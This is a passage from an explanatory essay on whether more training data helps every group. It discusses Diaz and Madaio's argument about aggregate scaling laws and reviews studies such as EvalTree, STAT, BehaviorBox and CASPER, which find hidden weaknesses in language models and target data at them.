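An exact power law starting at 40.2% would end at 5.0%, less than a percentage point below the average in the last row. A developer who plotted only the average would see it closely follow a power law, even though the model still got half of the small group's questions wrong.

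Developers can check whether real averages hide such groups by plotting a separate curve for each group. Diaz and Madaio suggest checking whether a scaling law still holds when a different community collects or labels the test data. As with the group learning curves for smaller models, someone has to identify the groups first.

Some groups might gain little from more web text because large collections of it may leave out people who rely on radio for information, who use the internet without writing on websites, or who speak languages with little written text. If a web crawl contains no text from a community, a crawl ten times as large may not contain any either.

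Diaz and Madaio ran no experiments, but they cite cases in which scale made results worse. In a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, models trained on a larger collection of web images were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. Three other studies, all from 2021, found that larger models produced more toxic language, answered questions less truthfully or were worse at detecting biased language. Those three varied the size of the model, so they are weak evidence about adding data. They also provide little evidence about current models.

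### Whose standard of quality?

Audits such as *Gender Shades* apply one measure to every group and compare the results, but most of Diaz and Madaio's argument concerns what happens when groups disagree about the measure. For example, a developer could judge a program that suggests words by how many suggestions people accept, how much they edit afterwards or how long they take to finish a text. Suggestions that work well for quick messages may be a nuisance to someone writing a story.

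Their argument has four steps:

1. A test score reflects the people whose data is in the test set.
2. A larger test set contains more groups.
3. Some of these groups have values that no single measure can satisfy.
4. The risk that the chosen measure misrepresents some group therefore grows with the data.

The second step is plausible, but it doesn't apply directly to most scaling laws. Researchers usually keep the test set fixed while they enlarge the training set, so the number of groups in the test set doesn't change. The argument applies better to a company whose product spreads from a few thousand early users to people all over the world.

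The third step is also partly empirical, and Diaz and Madaio cite good evidence for it, such as findings that annotators from different demographic groups often disagree about which comments are hateful or toxic. But no measurement can settle whose judgment a model should follow. If a company collects a million more comments labelled by the same kind of people, its model will match those people's judgments more closely, and a group that disagrees with them may find the new model worse. More data of this kind can't remove the answers that group objects to, because the test counts those answers as correct and the group's preferred answers as mistakes.

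A language model can avoid some of these conflicts by adapting its answers to the user. The developer still has to decide which answers to reward in training and which score to report.

### Rare facts, images and languages

The clearest measurements of how scale affects rare material come from studies that count how often something appears in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. This is an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

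This pattern may exist partly because obscure facts are also harder in other ways. To check, Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents for some questions from the training data and retrained a model. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so having the documents in the training data did improve accuracy.

Untargeted data helps with rare facts, but as slowly as it helps any small group. A developer who knows which facts are missing can collect documents about them or let the model look the facts up. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents along with the question made it less dependent on what it had seen in training.

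*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. Across 34 models and five training sets, steady gains in performance on a visual concept required exponentially more examples of it. These models are also old now, and newer ones may learn more from each example.

Diaz and Madaio discuss the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of limited size gets worse at individual languages as developers add more of them. Languages with little text tend to suffer most. One study they cite, by Chang and colleagues (2023), trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. With larger datasets, adding other languages began to hurt performance. The likely cause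 is the models' limited capacity, so the result doesn't show how large the gaps are in today's much larger models.

Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that researchers have found ways to reduce this competition. But these methods require a known list of languages and a way to measure performance in each. No such list exists for most of the other groups that use a language model, including groups within a single language. For example, a test set of "English" speech can hide a higher error rate for speakers of African-American English. Researchers measured this higher error rate in speech-recognition systems in 2020.

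### How EvalTree finds weaknesses

Methods such as GEORGE look for groups within a class, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs. A set of questions for a language model often has no classes to start from. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, instead sort the questions by the abilities needed to answer them. Their program builds a tree:

1. A language model reads each test question with its correct answer and describes the ability it requires.
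2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. The program divides the questions into clusters with similar descriptions, divides each cluster again, and continues down to single questions.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, a language model writes a description for each branch that covers everything below it.

The program then calculates a model's accuracy on every branch. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships using trigonometry. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these scores don't indicate where current models make errors.

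A developer chooses an accuracy threshold, such as 40%, and the program tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below it. The program reports a weak branch only if all the sizeable branches directly beneath it are weak too. For example, if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at simple sums, the program should report abstract algebra, not algebra as a whole.

Weaknesses are hard to detect this way in branches with few questions. With an accuracy threshold of 40% and the usual 5% significance level, a branch of 100 questions counts as weak if the model gets at most 31 right. A branch of 20 counts only if the model gets at most three right, and a branch of five can't count even if every answer is wrong. Zeng and colleagues also don't correct for testing many branches, so a developer should check any flagged weakness on new questions.

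The researchers compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff asks a language model to compare 50 questions a model got wrong with 50 it got right, and QualEval sorts the questions into a fixed number of abilities. In one test, the researchers simulated a model with ten planted weaknesses. It answered 70% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 14% of those that involved a planted weakness. On average, 71% of the questions covered by each weakness EvalTree reported involved a planted one, compared with 48% for TextDiff and 35% for QualEval. However, EvalTree covered only 81% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 95% and nearly 100% for the other two methods. The simulated model's gap in accuracy was also much larger than the one found in GPT-4o mini.

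All three methods produced some doubtful results on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. TextDiff listed matrices as a weakness, although the model answered 60% of the matrix questions correctly, compared with 48.7% of all questions. EvalTree listed working with different numeral systems as a weakness, but the model's score there was 46.5%, only 2.2 percentage points below its overall score.

A weak branch can also result from a problem with the scoring. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and GPT-4 tended to refuse them. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time in this branch, compared with 51% across the site. Training GPT-4 on more examples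 like the winning answers would have raised its ranking by making it more willing to write toxic text. This is the kind of conflict Diaz and Madaio describe, because whether the branch is a weakness depends on whether the voters or the developers set the standard.

### Does data aimed at the weaknesses work better?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the weaknesses EvalTree finds are useful for choosing training data, so their experiment tests the 2018 claim on language models. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for mathematics and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems. They searched for weaknesses on 4,000 mathematics problems and 600 programming problems, and kept another 1,000 mathematics problems and 400 programming problems for the final test.

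They chose the training examples in five ways:

- In the generic method, GPT-4o mini wrote new problems from a broad description, such as "general mathematical reasoning" with a list of topics.
- In three targeted methods, GPT-4o mini wrote each new problem for one of the weaknesses that EvalTree, TextDiff or QualEval had found.
- For reference, they also took existing problems at random from the set used to find the weaknesses.

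Each method supplied 128 problems, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. To keep the comparison fair, all three targeted methods used the same number of weaknesses, nine for mathematics and five for programming. Each time GPT-4o mini wrote a new problem, the researchers gave it five existing ones as examples, which in the targeted methods came from the weakness being targeted. They then trained the models further on the 128 problems and answers, repeating this five times with different random seeds.

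The table shows the percentage of test problems that the models solved before and after training on EvalTree's data. The last row gives results for a tree built with a different clustering method.

| Training data | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.7 | 29.2 |
| EvalTree | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| EvalTree with a different tree | 52.9 | 33.4 |

EvalTree's data raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on MATH and 7.7 on DS-1000, more than any other method's data. The gain on MATH was 2.5 times the gain from the generic problems, which implies that the generic problems raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. This fits the weak reading of the claim, because untargeted data still helped, though less than the same number of targeted examples.

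The random existing problems matter more for the 2018 claim than the generic ones, because they are the closest thing in the experiment to collecting more data in the same way as before. They raised average accuracy almost as much as EvalTree's targeted data did, so much of EvalTree's lead over the generic method may come from the poor quality of the generic problems. Zeng and colleagues don't treat the existing problems as a direct comparison, because problems from the same source as the test have an unfair advantage and a developer may not have any more of them. But the 2018 claim is about exactly that kind of data.

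The accuracies cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the weak branches caught up. Building the tree differently made little difference on MATH but nearly halved the gain on DS-1000, so the benefit of targeting depends on how the program groups the problems. And 128 examples is very few, so it's unclear whether the methods would still differ after 100,000.

*STAT* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that untargeted data can fail. It reports that language models often improve little or not at all when developers train them further on data similar to what they have already seen, such as more MATH problems. In its method, a stronger model lists the skills a task needs, labels each example with the skills it requires, and records which skills the weaker model fails to use. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), describes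 using this record either to give more weight to existing examples that need the missing skills or to have the stronger model write new ones. He, Panigrahi and colleagues found that both approaches could improve models where ordinary further training had stalled.

This finding is consistent with the gain from random problems in the EvalTree experiment. More problems of one kind will barely improve a model that has already learned what it can from them, but another model may still improve a lot. Developers can check whether a model can still improve by first training it on a small random batch.

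### Comparing two models word by word

Unlike EvalTree, which needs test questions with correct answers, BehaviorBox needs only ordinary text. Tjuatja and Neubig used it to compare large and small models. It looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, so a developer could use it to compare a model before and after adding training data.

For each word, the program combines 768 numbers describing its context with the two models' probabilities for that word. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 3,000 features from all the words. The program gathers up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly and keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words differ enough. A language model describes what the words have in common, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

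Tjuatja and Neubig ran the program on about 80 million words from websites, books, academic papers, code and Wikipedia. They also measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. The smaller Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), and so did the larger ones (8.77 and 8.76). Yet they found more differences between these closely matched models than in any other comparison. Many of the differences involved formatting. For example, Llama predicted tabs and quotation marks better.

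A worse average can also hide improvements. Training the smaller Llama model for conversation raised its perplexity from 9.9 to 13.9, but the conversational version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished it from the original.

These results show that average scores can miss real differences, but not that the differences harm anyone, since a misplaced tab matters less than a wrong medical answer. BehaviorBox also can't detect a group on which both models do equally badly. If a company doubles its training data and the new model is no better at some dialect, BehaviorBox will find no difference there, even though the 2018 claim is about this kind of failure.

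### Which cases to retest after a change

Companies often replace the language model in a product or change its instructions, and rerunning every test can be expensive. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which groups of test cases to run first. They tried it on four changes to a program that uses a language model to fix reported software faults. In the table, a group got worse if the new version failed on more of the group's cases than the old one.

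| Change | Faults fixed before | Faults fixed after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four changes, the overall result improved while 7 to 13 groups got worse. This is only limited evidence that improving the average can make results worse for some groups, even with recent models, because each group has just 5 to 19 cases and a single additional failure is enough for it to count as worse.

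CASPER's grouping method makes such failures more likely to show up. It groups cases in which the program behaved similarly, for example by spending a similar share of its effort on testing, and which the old version either mostly fixed or mostly failed to fix. On average, at least 97% of the cases in a group had the same outcome. If the old version fixed every case in a group, the new one can only match it or do worse. If a group has eight such cases and the new version has a 3% chance of failing on each, there is a 22% chance that the group will count as worse. Some of the reported declines may therefore be only occasional failures spread across the test set.

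Muse and colleagues run one to four cases from each group on the new version, then use records of how the program behaved to rank first the groups they predict got worse. On a scale where a higher score means finding the worsened groups sooner, a random order scored 0.40 to 0.45. CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.54 with one case per group and 0.58 to 0.61 with four. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 12 versions of the method for each comparison. The method can also save little testing when groups are small, since running four cases from a group of five is nearly a full retest.

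CASPER can help a company catch a decline before its users do, but it doesn't show what data to collect. The cases in each of its groups share a way of working, such as repeatedly editing the same file, but may have no topic in common. To request new training examples, a developer would still have to read the failed cases and work out what kind of fault they involve.
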